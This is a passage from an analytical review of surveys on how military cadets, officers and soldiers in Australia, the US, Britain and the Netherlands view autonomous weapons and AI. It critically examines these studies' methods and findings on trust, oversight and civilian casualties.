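Fewer than 12 per cent thought it important that robots might reduce harm to enemy combatants. Galliott and Wyatt call this a warning sign and recommend more ethics training. A more innocent explanation is that enemy combatants are lawful targets, so cadets saw no reason to judge a weapon by whether it harms them less. But the question did not distinguish lawful targets from enemies who are wounded or surrendering, whom the law protects, and a robot that cannot recognise surrender would be a serious problem.

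The cadets were less concerned about how robots might affect the armed forces themselves. Of the cadets, 18.4 per cent rated a conflict with service values as unimportant or somewhat unimportant, and 11.8 per cent rated psychological effects the same way. About 13 per cent did not know how to rate them. These are the risks people are least likely to appreciate before serving, so the low ratings may reflect inexperience more than a considered view.

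### Monitoring and transparency as conditions

In a separate paper on design, Galliott and Wyatt used the survey to examine what would help or hinder junior officers in controlling an autonomous system. They conclude that the quality of the system's decision-making would be a greater barrier to trusted deployment than its ease of use or how officers feel about using such a weapon. Its decisions would have to be robust, reliable and transparent, and the people nominally in charge would have to be able to monitor it meaningfully.

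The questionnaire made transparency fairly concrete. It asked about five kinds of information, which would tell an officer

- who had authorised the robot's actions,
- what the robot planned to do,
- how much risk it would accept in choosing targets,
- whether it had understood an instruction, and
- how confident it was in the decisions behind its actions.

A record of who authorised an action helps an investigator after the event, while a description of planned actions helps a supervisor before it. Suppose a robot is about to fire at a vehicle near the edge of its area. An officer who sees the plan and the robot's only moderate confidence has grounds to doubt it, but this information is useless if it arrives as the robot fires.

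None of the five would let the officer stop the robot. Monitoring puts a human on the loop only if the officer also has a working override. The cadets' wish to monitor is good evidence that they wanted to know what the robot was doing, but weaker evidence about how much control they wanted over it. An officer might want the information in order to approve each shot, veto a bad one or keep the platoon out of the way.

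The low priority the cadets gave to ease of use is also somewhat suspect, because people who have never operated a system tend to underrate how much a confusing control can matter. A clearer display might have warned the Patriot officer in 2003 that readying the launchers would fire a missile. Such a display would have been both easier to use and more transparent, so designers cannot really trade one quality for the other.

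Another paper from the same survey, Galliott and Wyatt's *A consideration of how emerging military leaders perceive themes in the autonomous weapon system discourse* (2021), covers blame. Cadets had to imagine that the area-bound robot made an error while working inside its area and according to the manufacturer's instructions. They ranked who should be held responsible, from 1 for "most responsible" to 7 for "somewhat responsible". Even last place implied some responsibility, so cadets could not fully clear anyone on the list. This makes the ranking a poor way to identify people who believe in a responsibility gap, where a machine causes harm and no human can fairly be held responsible.

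Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka interpret the academy data more favourably in *Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems*, arguing that Australian cadets are open to working with autonomous systems "under the right conditions". The willingness figures are consistent with this, since nearly nine in ten cadets accepted a robot with some autonomous functions as long as an operator remained in control. The chapter entered Deakin University's online repository in 2025, but it was published in a 2021 book and contains no newer fieldwork.

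One theme of the chapter is whether cadets would prefer to oversee a robot or carry out a mission themselves. Cadets who accept robots as teammates may still not want to oversee them, if they joined the Army to lead soldiers rather than watch a screen. Galliott and colleagues connect the choice to a change in what soldiering means, as armed forces become more like ordinary employers and rely less on the idea of service as a calling. They also warn of "moral deskilling", the loss of moral judgement through lack of practice. Officers who rarely make decisions about force themselves may become worse at recognising a machine's bad decisions, which they must be able to do to supervise it.

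### How far the results still apply

The respondents were students in early 2019. They had not commanded a platoon, and they knew the more independent robots only from a sentence in the questionnaire. Galliott and Wyatt defend the choice of cadets on the ground that they would be the ones to lead teams of humans and robots, which is reasonable. But those who stayed in the forces now have several years of service, which could have made autonomy seem more ordinary if they worked with dependable drones, or less so if they experienced even a single bad failure.

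The cadets answered more than three years before ChatGPT was released, and few of them can have imagined software that drafts plans or summarises intelligence in plain language. The survey was about armed robots in a combat team. Galliott and Wyatt suggest a further study of whether attitudes change when the system is a digital assistant that sorts intelligence in a battalion command post. Their figures therefore provide little evidence about attitudes to using AI for the planning and staff work that Finnish officers had in mind, and a cadet who rejected the self-tasking robot might have welcomed such an assistant.

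No repeat of the survey appears to have been published, so it is unclear whether willingness would fall at the same point today. *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024) deals with trust rather than willingness, and with American cadets. Later research at the University of New South Wales in Canberra has studied behaviour rather than attitudes. Riotact (2023), a local news site, described an experiment in which participants, mainly second- and third-year trainee officers from the academy, judged recorded scenarios first without AI and a day later with it. That order makes the effect of the AI hard to separate from the effect of practice.

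*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2024) reports a more controlled series of experiments. Participants decided whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without software that detects and labels objects on a screen. The labels made no significant difference in fairly simple situations where people felt confident in what they saw. This result does not extend to situations where the view is poor or the target ambiguous, which is when an officer most needs such software.

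## US war college officers and cadets, 2023 onward

Paul Lushenko, a lieutenant colonel on the faculty of the US Army War College, randomly varied the descriptions he gave American officers to see which details changed their answers. The Finnish and Australian researchers had given every respondent the same descriptions. Lushenko's respondents, most of them between 36 and 55, were students at his college in Carlisle, Pennsylvania, and at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island. The United States will draw its generals and admirals from this group, which makes them close counterparts of the Finnish general staff students.

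Lushenko ran two experiments at these colleges in October 2023. One varied only the level of the decisions an AI system makes and who oversees it. The other was the conjoint experiment with nine features. He treats them as separate studies, but some officers may have taken part in both, so agreement between the results is weaker evidence than it would be from two unconnected groups.

Lushenko's article on the simpler experiment gives no sample size. His essay *Trust but verify* (2024), which the Modern War Institute at West Point had published a few days earlier, reports nearly 100 usable responses and more than 800 ratings for the conjoint. Each officer rated nine descriptions, so at least 89 officers took part. In November 2023 he gave the conjoint to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares students for commissions, and collected more than 4,000 ratings.

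Lushenko used convenience samples, made up of people he could reach. He warns against sweeping generalisation in his 2024 essay, but in his 2026 article on the conjoint he calls the officers representative of those attending the two colleges. The warning is sounder, because nine ratings from each officer make the effects of the descriptions easier to detect but don't make 100 officers more typical of the American military.

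### Approval without trust

The simpler experiment had five groups, as Lushenko explained in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023), an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Four groups each read about an AI-enhanced technology with one of the combinations below. The baseline group read a scenario that specified neither the level nor the oversight. All the officers then rated their trust in the technology and their support for it, each from 1 to 5.

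| | Human oversight | Machine oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical decisions, on the battlefield | Centaur warfare | Minotaur warfare |
| Strategic decisions, about the conduct of the war | Mosaic warfare | Singleton warfare |

In centaur warfare, named after the creature with a human head and a horse's body, people do the thinking. In minotaur warfare, named after the creature with a bull's head and a human body, the machine does. Mosaic warfare would use algorithms to predict an enemy's next moves or compare strategies while people keep overall control. In singleton warfare, the machine would have wide freedom to shape the strategy.

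Officers had the least trust in singleton warfare, 18.8 per cent below the baseline group, while trust in mosaic warfare was 10.5 per cent below the baseline. If the baseline group had averaged 3, the differences would be about 0.6 and 0.3 of a point. Both differences in average trust were statistically significant, but only the difference for singleton warfare was significant when Lushenko estimated average marginal effects.

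Trust fell less for mosaic warfare, which suggests that human oversight partly reassures officers when AI contributes to strategy. Their trust was still lower than that of officers who had read nothing about oversight. Perhaps the word "strategic" made the stakes seem higher, or the baseline group imagined a more modest technology.

Support for singleton warfare was similar, at 18.3 per cent below the baseline. But officers supported minotaur warfare the most of the four kinds, even though it puts a machine in charge. Lushenko writes that officers "consistently prefer human control", which fits the strategic half of the experiment better than the tactical half. A more accurate summary is that they preferred human control of strategy and were more willing to support machine control in battle.

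It is less clear what kind of machine control they supported. Lushenko defines minotaur warfare as machines controlling humans in combat, for instance a patrol of soldiers. But he also equates machine oversight with "killer robots", weapons that choose targets with the human off the loop. Soldiers directed by software still fire the weapons and can refuse to, which is not possible with a killer robot. Many Finnish officers objected to AI that makes decisions about human lives, so it would be useful to know whether the Americans endorsed software that commands soldiers, weapons that choose their own targets, or both.

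Officers in the minotaur group gave significantly higher ratings for support than for trust. Lushenko calls this misalignment a serious problem and concludes that officers can approve of technologies they do not trust. This conclusion holds for the average ratings, but they do not show how many individual officers approved of the technology despite distrusting it. An officer who answered 4 for support and 3 for trust would add to the gap without distrusting the technology.

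Lushenko suggests that officers expect AI to shorten the time between finding a target and hitting it, which senior leaders see as the key to defeating a strong adversary. He also thinks they may feel obliged to embrace a way of fighting that Army and Navy plans already assume. In the Army War College podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Lushenko discusses the same finding with Sparrow and Henschke and attributes it to military leaders' belief that AI will transform war. The experiment varied neither the speed of the technology nor the pressure from superiors, so both explanations are conjectures. A simpler explanation is that an officer might want the Army to buy a few such systems because nobody yet knows whether they deserve trust.

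Approval without trust causes problems if a unit receives a system that its commander supported buying but will not rely on. Lushenko warns in his 2026 article that sceptical users may intervene so often that they cancel the system's benefits. A supervisor on the loop who halts every action to check it puts a human back in the loop, and the Army loses the speed it bought the system to gain.

Lushenko also found that officers tended to trust AI more if they believed that other countries' adoption of it forces the United States to follow, or that their country has a moral obligation to use it abroad. Officers with more education trusted it less. These are correlations, so other differences between the officers could explain them. For example, an officer who is enthusiastic about AI may both trust it and worry about falling behind.

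At the end of the article, Lushenko asks whether officers who support tactical AI under machine oversight would also give it control of nuclear weapons. He admits that the idea may seem outlandish. The experiment offers little basis for it, since he varied the level of the decision and the type of oversight but not the weapon. Officers who support AI for tactical decisions might well refuse to let it launch nuclear weapons.

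### Cadets and the attitudes of their future commanders

In *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War*, Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow examined researchers' common assumption that young people who grew up with computers will trust AI in war. They used a classification of AI-enabled warfare similar to the one above. In the podcast, Lushenko says one finding was that training could bring cadets to trust and support minotaur warfare about as much as they already trust AI in strategic decisions.

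Cadets may currently be more comfortable with AI in strategy than with machines directing soldiers in battle. War college officers gave the most support to minotaur warfare, in which machines direct soldiers, and the least to singleton warfare. This difference may be because cadets would receive a minotaur's orders, whereas war college graduates are more likely to work in the headquarters that decides to use it. Any claim that training affects cadets' trust needs separate evidence, such as measurements of the same cadets' trust before and after a course.

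The philosopher Adam Henschke, who developed the minotaur idea with Sparrow, says in the podcast that a minotaur's decisions would mostly be strategic, with people doing the dirty work in the field. Lushenko uses the term only for tactical decisions, so support for minotaur warfare in his surveys is not support for everything Henschke means by it.

Sparrow warns against treating cadets' familiarity with computers as a reason to defer to their judgement. People who have lived with a technology may have learned that early fears about it were unfounded, or they may have stopped noticing that those fears were justified. He thinks training matters more than familiarity. Airlines have operated well with automation partly because they teach crews that instruments can be wrong and make them keep practising the skills needed to check them.

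Lushenko describes a classroom exercise at the War College in which one group of students made a plan without AI, another used AI to look for anything they had missed, and a third used it from the start to write the policy. The students' feedback convinced him that officers need enough experience of their own to recognise bad output. He gives no measurements of the groups' work, so the exercise illustrates his argument more than it tests it. Trust surveys have a related limit, because a high rating from someone who cannot recognise an error is not evidence that the software is good. A 2025 experiment at West Point tested how cadets actually use an algorithm's advice.

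### Nine features and their effects

Lushenko published the conjoint experiment in full in January 2026. Before rating the nine descriptions, each officer read that Army forces had adopted the technology against an adversary of similar strength.

Lushenko reports marginal means and average marginal component effects (AMCEs). A marginal mean is the average rating of all the descriptions that share a given feature. Fully autonomous technologies had a marginal mean of 0.59, averaged across the purposes, levels of precision and casualty figures that appeared with them. An AMCE is a feature's marginal mean minus the baseline's. The baseline, mixed-initiative autonomy, had a marginal mean of 0.68, so the AMCE of full autonomy is 0.59 − 0.68 = −0.09.

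Multiplying a marginal mean by four and adding one converts it back to the original scale. On that scale, full autonomy averaged 3.36 out of 5 and mixed-initiative autonomy 3.72, a difference of 0.36 points. Lushenko sometimes describes an AMCE as a change in the probability of trust, which is misleading because officers gave ratings, not yes-or-no answers. An effect of −0.09 does not mean that 9 per cent fewer officers trusted the technology.

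The table gives the main effects from his model without control variables. Where he reports several levels, it shows the most informative ones.

| Feature | Baseline | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Platform (air, ground or space) | Air | No clear effect |
| Purpose | Strikes | Intelligence collection +0.07; protection +0.05 |
| Precision | Moderate | Maximum +0.11 |
| Autonomy | Mixed-initiative | Full −0.09; manual operation also lowered trust |
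| Civilian casualties | 0–2 | Highest level −0.31 |
| Friendly soldiers saved | 0–2 | Trust rose as the technology saved more, with a threshold around 200–220 |
| Contribution to the mission | Medium | High +0.05 |
| Regulation | None | International +0.09 |
| Other country using it | Saudi Arabia | No clear effect |

The effects of maximum precision, full autonomy and civilian casualties would each arise by chance in fewer than one in a thousand such experiments if the feature made no difference. The effect of protection is less certain. It meets only a lenient threshold, a one-in-ten probability of arising by chance if protection made no difference, and in a table with this many comparisons, one or two such results could easily be flukes.

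Lushenko also checked whether officers were paying attention. He showed them one scenario twice, before and after the nine rated tasks, and their answers agreed 87 per cent of the time. He also treated completion times of between one and ten minutes as a sign of attentiveness. The one-minute minimum is lenient, since it allows about five seconds for each description of nine features. Controlling for attention and reliability did not change his main results.

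### Full autonomy lowers trust without producing distrust

These officers' trust in fully autonomous technologies averaged 0.59 on the rescaled measure, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.56 to 0.62. That is clearly above the midpoint of 0.5, which corresponds to a 3 on the original scale, neither trust nor distrust. On average, the officers leaned towards trusting full autonomy, though they trusted it less than shared control.

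The officers' written comments suggest a more negative attitude than their average of 0.59 does. One officer distrusted any autonomous system without human oversight, and another would never fully trust AI, however good it became. Officers with firm objections may have been more likely to write comments, or those who commented may have been thinking of autonomous weapons, while the 0.59 also covers autonomous communications relays and intelligence drones. The average could also combine very high ratings of autonomy from some officers with very low ratings from others.

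The result also differs from Lushenko's account of his simpler experiment, in which officers generally distrusted AI-enhanced weapons. Both surveys took place at the same colleges in the same month, so a change in officers' attitudes over time cannot explain the difference. It probably arose because officers in the conjoint experiment read how precise a technology was and what it had achieved, and some of those details were reassuring. Officers who have to imagine a system's performance may assume it is worse.

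Officers also trusted manual operation less than mixed-initiative autonomy. Lushenko reports that trust in manual operation differed significantly from trust in both other settings, and since full autonomy had the lowest average, manual operation must lie between the two. More human control did not always mean more trust, which he interprets as a difficulty in balancing oversight. There may also be a practical reason, because AI adds little to a technology that a person has to operate by hand, and the operator may be the slowest part of it in a fast battle.

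This is the best evidence so far that officers want a middle position rather than as much control as possible. But the mixed-initiative setting was worded vaguely, so the evidence does not show whether they wanted a human in the loop or on the loop.

### Autonomous strikes and the figure of −0.12

Lushenko also reports an effect of −0.12 for fully autonomous technology used in strikes. The design of the analysis suggests that this is not in addition to the −0.09 for autonomy in general.

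The regression coefficients measure differences from a baseline, which here is a mixed-initiative system used for strikes. When the model allows the effect of autonomy to depend on purpose, the coefficient for full autonomy is its effect on trust in strike systems. Moving a strike system from mixed-initiative to full autonomy therefore lowers trust by 0.12 in total. The other figures Lushenko gives from the same analysis fit this reading. Trust rises by 0.10 to 0.11 when a mixed-initiative system does intelligence collection, communications relay or protection instead of strikes.

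The −0.09 is an average over all purposes, so the effect on non-lethal systems must be smaller than 0.12. If the four purposes in his results came up equally often, the average for the other three is x in

(−0.12 + 3x) / 4 = −0.09,

which gives x = −0.08. Full autonomy thus costs about 0.12 for strikes and 0.08 for everything else. The difference is in the direction Lushenko expected, but it amounts to only a sixth of a point on the original scale. The −0.12 is significantly different from zero, which does not establish that it is significantly different from −0.08. His statement in the 2024 essay that trust falls "sharply" for autonomous lethal operations therefore needs a direct comparison with non-lethal ones to support it.

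The published figures also allow a rough estimate of officers' trust in autonomous strike systems. Trust averaged 0.68 for intelligence collection, an estimated 0.07 higher than for strikes, so strikes averaged about 0.61. If trust in manually operated strike systems lay between the other two settings, autonomous strike systems averaged between 0.53 and 0.57. That range is close to the midpoint, and only about 70 ratings would have concerned such a system, so the true average could lie on either side. On average, then, these officers seem to have been undecided about even the most controversial use, with no strong tendency to distrust it.

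### What precision can make up for

Suppose the Army has a mixed-initiative system of moderate precision and is considering replacing it with a fully autonomous one of maximum precision. Full autonomy lowers the average rating by 0.09 and maximum precision raises it by 0.11. Adding the two gives

−0.09 + 0.11 = +0.02.

On these figures, officers would trust the new system about as much as the old one. The gain of 0.02 is less than a tenth of a point on the original scale, and it can't be distinguished from zero because the averages are uncertain by about ±0.03. If the system carries out strikes, the loss from autonomy is 0.12 and the changes add up to −0.01.

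The addition works only if precision matters equally for autonomous and supervised systems, which is doubtful. One officer wrote that a strike system with no human to hold accountable should be more than 95 per cent accurate, which suggests that precision matters more when nobody is supervising. If many officers thought this way, maximum precision would make up for more than the sum implies, and moderate precision would hurt an autonomous system more. Lushenko could check this by estimating the effect of precision separately for each level of autonomy.

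The officers were rating their trust, and nobody asked them to give up supervision in return for accuracy. The sum therefore does not mean that they would accept an unsupervised weapon if it were precise enough.

Trust averaged 0.59 at moderate precision, 0.62 at substantial precision and 0.70 at maximum precision. Most of the gain came at the last step, so a developer who improves a mediocre system to a fairly good one is unlikely to gain much trust.

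The cadets who took the conjoint survey in November 2023 trusted the technologies more than the war college officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate ones, especially if the technology contributed a great deal to the mission. Lushenko rejects misplaced optimism as an explanation. But the cadets accepted a higher risk of attacking the wrong target in return for success, which may be more troubling than optimism in people who will command soldiers within a few years. The two groups differ in age, rank and experience, and the survey cannot separate the effects of these. Lushenko cites research suggesting that people of the cadets' generation are sceptical of AI.

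### Civilian deaths outweigh autonomy

Civilian casualties lowered trust more than any other feature. Raising civilian deaths from 0–2 to the highest level reduced average trust by 0.31, or about one and a quarter points on the original scale. Technologies at the highest level averaged 0.47, the only marginal mean Lushenko discusses that is below the midpoint. Adding back the 0.31 gives an average of about 0.78 for technologies that caused 0–2 civilian deaths.

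The effect of civilian deaths is more than three times as large as that of full autonomy, but this comparison depends on the levels Lushenko chose. One officer's comment mentions technologies that caused between 1,000 and 2,000 civilian deaths. If the scale had stopped at 20 deaths, casualties would probably have had a smaller effect. The results support the conclusion that officers cared a great deal about mass civilian deaths, but not that they cared three times as much about civilians as about control.

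Officers weighed these deaths against other outcomes. The same officer distrusted a technology that killed more than a thousand civilians to save at most two soldiers, but would accept civilian casualties if the technology saved at least as many American soldiers as it killed civilians. Others also compared the numbers of civilian and military dead. But Lushenko found that officers lost trust in technologies that caused more than 20–22 civilian deaths, no matter how much those technologies contributed to the mission.

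He also infers that officers expect to lose at least about 20 soldiers in a war, and contrasts this with the theory that remote weapons have made war nearly riskless for those who use them. But his descriptions gave the number of friendly soldiers the technology saved, not the number who died. An officer can require that a weapon save many lives without having any view of how many losses are normal.

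The casualty figures make the ratings harder to interpret. When a description says that a thousand civilians died, an officer is judging a known outcome more than predicting how the technology will perform. A low rating may therefore express disapproval of the outcome, and an officer could give a 1 to a weapon that performed exactly as intended.

People often argue that human supervision prevents mistakes that kill civilians. Lushenko varied casualties separately from autonomy, so the −0.09 is the difference between autonomous and supervised systems with the same range of civilian deaths, precision and mission success. Officers still preferred the supervised ones. They may have expected the autonomous system to do worse next time, or valued a human decision for reasons other than its results.

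### Regulation and the behaviour of rivals

Officers wanted some regulation, but its source made little difference to their trust. International regulation raised trust by 0.09 compared with no regulation, almost exactly offsetting the loss from full autonomy. Trust averaged 0.67 for technologies under international regulation and 0.66 for those under American regulation. Lushenko nevertheless emphasises international regulation in his conclusions, and one officer said that international oversight was needed to ensure compliance with international law.

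After the rating tasks, Lushenko also asked officers about their own views. Those who favoured congressional approval trusted the technologies more, by 0.14, though the result is statistically significant only at the 10% level. Lushenko reports this as approval by Congress increasing trust, but approval was not one of the nine features, so the result does not show how a vote in Congress would affect trust.

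He had expected officers to trust a technology more if China or Russia also used it, but they did not. Nearly all of them identified the two countries as adversaries, so ignorance of the rivalry cannot explain the result. Some comments suggest that an adversary's use of a technology could lower trust instead. One officer reasoned that if China had adopted the technology, it might also have developed ways to defeat it. If this worry lowered some ratings while fear of falling behind raised others, the two effects could have cancelled out in the average.

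The result is compatible with what Finnish officers said, because they cited Russia's use of AI as a reason to approve of military AI rather than to trust it. It is harder to reconcile with Lushenko's simpler experiment, in which officers who worried about an AI arms race trusted the technology more. In this sample, news of a rival's adoption did not build trust. The conjoint is the better test of that effect because he changed the facts that each officer read, whereas in the simpler experiment he compared officers with different beliefs.

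### Battlefield technology or strategic advice

The officers in Lushenko's survey read a scenario about a new technology that Army forces use against an adversary on the ground, in the air or in space, for purposes such as strikes and intelligence collection. The features he names do not include advising a president or comparing war plans. Yet his 2026 article presents the survey as a study of trust in AI for strategic-level decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis or how to end a war. His 2024 essay more accurately describes it as being about trust in AI "on the battlefield".

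He anticipates the objection and replies that war college officers probably draw on the same considerations at every level, because their job is to turn tactical operations into plans that serve strategic aims. He adds that senior British officers also seem to rely on a consistent set of factors. He suggests that scholars who disagree can repeat the survey with scenarios about deterrence or the end of a war.

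The reply is plausible for some features. An officer who wants accuracy and oversight from a drone will probably want them from planning software as well. It is less plausible for the size of the effects, or even for what the features mean. A strike is precise if it hits the right target, but there may be no agreed way to tell whether advice to escalate was precise. "Full autonomy" would also mean something different for software that recommends a strategy than for a weapon that fires by itself, because the software leaves the action to people.

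Lushenko's simpler experiment found that officers' attitudes changed with the level of decision, and he cites his work with Sparrow as evidence that service members distinguish between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room. The conjoint is therefore good evidence about which features make these officers trust a military technology in battle, but much weaker evidence about whether they would trust software that advises them to start, widen or end a war.

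## Surveys of British, Dutch and US Army personnel

In a 2026 article, Lushenko cites a British study to support his view that senior officers judge AI by much the same considerations at every level of war. He describes *Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere* (2025), by Miron, Sattler and colleagues, as research on how senior officers at Britain's Joint Services Command and Staff College view AI in tactical, operational and strategic decisions. Such a study would closely match the Finnish survey, because staff college students are at a career stage similar to that of the Finnish respondents.

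But the British study is about human augmentation, and its abstract does not mention AI. The abstract defines human augmentation as using science or technology to push a person's physical or psychological performance beyond normal human limits. A drug that keeps a pilot alert for two days would be an example.

Miron and colleagues held nine focus groups and ran an online survey of 43 serving military personnel. Participants judged the importance and appropriateness of nine ethical principles that the researchers had already proposed. Some principles, such as informed consent, privacy and dignity, protect the individual. Others, such as necessity, accountability and compliance with international law, concern how armed forces justify and answer for the technology. The abstract refers to the technology's development, adoption and implementation, but does not rank the principles or compare tactical,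 operational and strategic uses.

An officer's desire for accountability when the Army gives soldiers a drug does not show how closely that officer thinks a human should supervise a weapon. Lushenko may have seen a parallel because a few of the principles resemble features in his conjoint experiment, such as regulation. Without this study, he has little basis for suggesting that his American results extend to British officers, though the results themselves still stand.

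British research on AI in command does not measure how common particular attitudes are. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Won't Replace the General* (2025) draws on published work and interviews with defence practitioners, legal experts and people leading the adoption of AI. It identifies legal accountability and the limits of the technology among the main difficulties, and Finnish officers also mentioned both.

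### Autonomous weapons and the emergency stop

Dutch researchers compared autonomous weapons with human-operated drones. Ilse Verdiesen began this work in a 2017 master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, and Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum (2019) published the results in *Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems*. They surveyed military personnel and civilian employees of the Dutch Ministry of Defence, along with a separate sample of the general public. The questionnaire covered nine values: blame, trust, harm, human dignity, confidence, expectations, support, fairness and anxiety.

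The defence staff were more anxious about the actions of autonomous weapons than about those of human-operated drones, which they thought showed more respect for human dignity. The public shared both views. The Dutch survey is a better test than the Australian one of whether military people are unusually comfortable with such weapons, because Galliott and Wyatt had to compare their cadets with a poll that asked a different question.

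Lushenko cites Verdiesen's thesis as an example of research claiming that service members uncritically defer to machines. The anxiety Verdiesen found doesn't fit that description well, but an anxious operator may still do what the machine recommends.

Both groups also attributed more agency, meaning the capacity to think and plan, to the autonomous weapon than to the drone. Some of their anxiety may therefore have been about the machine's apparent ability to think for itself, as well as the absence of an operator. Verdiesen and colleagues compared human operation with autonomy and did not cover the middle position that the Finnish officers are said to favour.

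American soldiers had more room to describe that position. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems*, report on surveys by the US Army's armaments centre, which develops weapons at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey. More than 130 soldiers, most of them American, answered between December 2023 and September 2024, some in person after field exercises and others online. There were four questionnaires:

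- 15 open questions about fully autonomous lethal weapons (88 respondents),
- 10 statements about battlefield robots in general, which soldiers rated by how far they agreed (140),
- 18 questions about how confident an AI would have to be before the soldier acted on its report (22), and
- 16 similar questions under looser and stricter rules for opening fire (10).

Some soldiers would never use a lethal autonomous weapon, while others would let AI identify, target and attack. Still others would accept such a weapon only if a human oversaw it, gave permission or pulled the trigger. Oversight may mean a human on the loop, whereas the other two conditions put a human in the loop. Mezzacappa and colleagues do not report how many soldiers held each position, so the survey shows the range of opinion but not what most soldiers thought. Soldiers were generally more comfortable with AI for detection,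 identification and surveillance, much as the officers in Lushenko's research trusted intelligence systems more than strike systems.

The respondents wanted commanders and operators to be able to control the weapon at every stage from finding a target to attacking it, including an emergency stop to prevent friendly fire and harm to bystanders. This is the clearest request in these surveys for the power to stop the weapon, which defines a human on the loop. But a soldier who insists on approving every shot may also want an emergency stop in case the machine malfunctions. The request therefore shows that soldiers want at least this much control, but not that they would be satisfied with it.

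An emergency stop also works only if somebody is close and attentive enough to use it. Soldiers wrote that AI systems would require them to stay nearby and be more vigilant, but they also expected the systems to reduce their workload. These expectations are hard to reconcile if one soldier has to watch each machine, though they might be compatible if the machine takes over carrying or scouting and needs close attention only when it is about to fire.

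### How accurate is accurate enough?

In their written answers, soldiers asked for at least 90 per cent accuracy in telling friend from foe. Some wanted 100 per cent accuracy in identifying friendly forces and civilians, with no chance of friendly fire. But on the questionnaire about AI confidence, they required an average level of only 70 to 80 per cent before acting.

These answers need not conflict. Accuracy is how often a system is right overall, while confidence is its estimate of how likely it is to be right in a particular case, so even a very accurate system may report 75 per cent confidence for a figure half hidden by trees. The confidence questions also covered several stages of an attack, and a soldier may need less certainty to take a closer look than to fire. They kept a human in the loop by describing a soldier who acts on an AI's report, and people may reasonably accept a less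 certain machine when they can check its answer themselves. Mezzacappa and colleagues urge caution about the thresholds because the two confidence questionnaires had only 22 and 10 respondents.

Even 90 per cent accuracy can be a weak safeguard where enemies are rare. Suppose 5 of the 100 people in a village are enemy fighters, and a system classifies 90 per cent of fighters and 90 per cent of everyone else correctly. On average it will label

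0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 95 = 4.5 + 9.5 = 14

people as fighters, and about two-thirds of them will be misidentified. A soldier who wants a limit on wrongful attacks would have to specify how often the system may mislabel a civilian, because an overall accuracy figure can hide that rate.

Soldiers also asked for evidence to help them set such limits, including how the system distinguishes friend from foe, its record on similar missions and its safe range. Those who would decide on its use most wanted to try it themselves in varied and adverse conditions. Next, they valued reports from soldiers who had done so, and they also wanted results from independent tests. The Finnish officers had similar conditions for relying on an AI-made operational picture but were less specific about who should do the testing.

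Mezzacappa and colleagues acknowledge that some questions were hard to read and did not distinguish semi-autonomous from fully autonomous weapons clearly enough. They recommend asking soldiers about a particular weapon after they have used it or at least seen it demonstrated. This would also help with a problem in the Australian and Finnish surveys, where respondents had to imagine the system they were rating.

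### A pilot overhead or a pilot far away

Macdonald and Schneider studied joint terminal attack controllers, who direct air strikes from the ground, and joint fires observers, who pass them information about targets. Both groups had more practical experience of the technology in question. In *Views from the Ground on the A-10 Debate* (2016), Schneider and Macdonald put the number of surveys and interviews at about 500. Their later essay, *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (2018), refers to about 450 controllers and observers from all the services, whom they questioned between 2014 and early 2015. They used a snowball sample, in which early participants lead researchers to others.

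Respondents chose between crewed and uncrewed aircraft in scenarios that varied the risk to aircrew, ground troops, the mission and civilians. Almost 90 per cent preferred a crewed aircraft when the enemy was nearby and the risk of friendly fire was high, according to the original 2017 article, as quoted in *Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018). When aircrew and ground troops were both at high risk, 63 per cent preferred a crewed aircraft, according to *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones* (Askonas and Howard, 2018).

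A human pilot flew each drone in the survey and operated its weapons from a distant station, so controllers who chose a crewed aircraft were not rejecting autonomy. Many said in interviews that they wanted a pilot with "skin in the game", flying low enough to share some of the danger. If soldiers feel the same way about AI, a supervisor at a distant screen may meet the formal requirement for human control without reassuring the troops whose lives depend on it.

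The aircraft's capabilities could explain part of the preference. Of the more than 100 comments that named a preferred aircraft, 48 per cent named the A-10, a crewed attack aircraft whose powerful gun controllers admired. But when researchers asked controllers in interviews whether they would rather have ten remotely piloted A-10s or one with a pilot aboard, they chose the one with a pilot. Both options were A-10s, so the gun cannot explain the choice. Askonas and Howard object that the question plays on attachment to a familiar aircraft, and compare it to asking a cavalryman in 1913 to choose between ten motor cars and a horse.

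Askonas, a doctoral researcher, and Howard, a former controller, attribute the results mainly to unfamiliarity with drones. On average, 20 per cent of the strikes and other missions that Macdonald and Schneider's respondents had controlled involved uncrewed aircraft. Respondents with an above-average share were slightly more favourable to drones, but a difference at least that large would arise by chance about three times in ten if experience had no effect. Those who had more contact with drone pilots were also more favourable, but this difference was not statistically significant either. The data therefore do not settle whether experience builds trust.

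Anderson and colleagues, who include senior pilots of the Predator and Reaper drones, argue that combat records contradict the survey. In the battle for Sirte in Libya, more than 70 per cent of Reaper strikes were close enough to friendly forces to put them at significant risk, some within 25 metres. Macdonald and Schneider define trust as willingness to use an aircraft, and by that definition the troops in Sirte trusted the Reaper. The strikes do not show that controllers would have chosen it over a crewed aircraft with an equally small missile. Anderson and colleagues accept that the narrower claim about which aircraft controllers prefer is worth exploring.

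Anderson and colleagues also question the sample. Fires observers are not certified to direct strikes, and about half of the Marine controllers are themselves aircrew from crewed aircraft, who may favour such aircraft. The critics have an obvious interest in the reputation of drones, but these objections do not depend on it. Their complaint about the date is also reasonable, because the survey closed as the campaign against the Islamic State was giving many more controllers experience of drones. *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018), a reply from the Washington think tank CNAS, accepts that the research identified real limitations of the drones of the time but predicts that troops will learn to trust them.

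Macdonald and Schneider's journal article *Battlefield Responses to New Technologies* (2019) extends the project's question from drones to how people on the battlefield respond to new technology in general. The 2014–15 survey is better evidence about attitudes to crewed and uncrewed aircraft than about attitudes to AI, because a controller talks to a Reaper's pilot by radio, much as they would to any other pilot.

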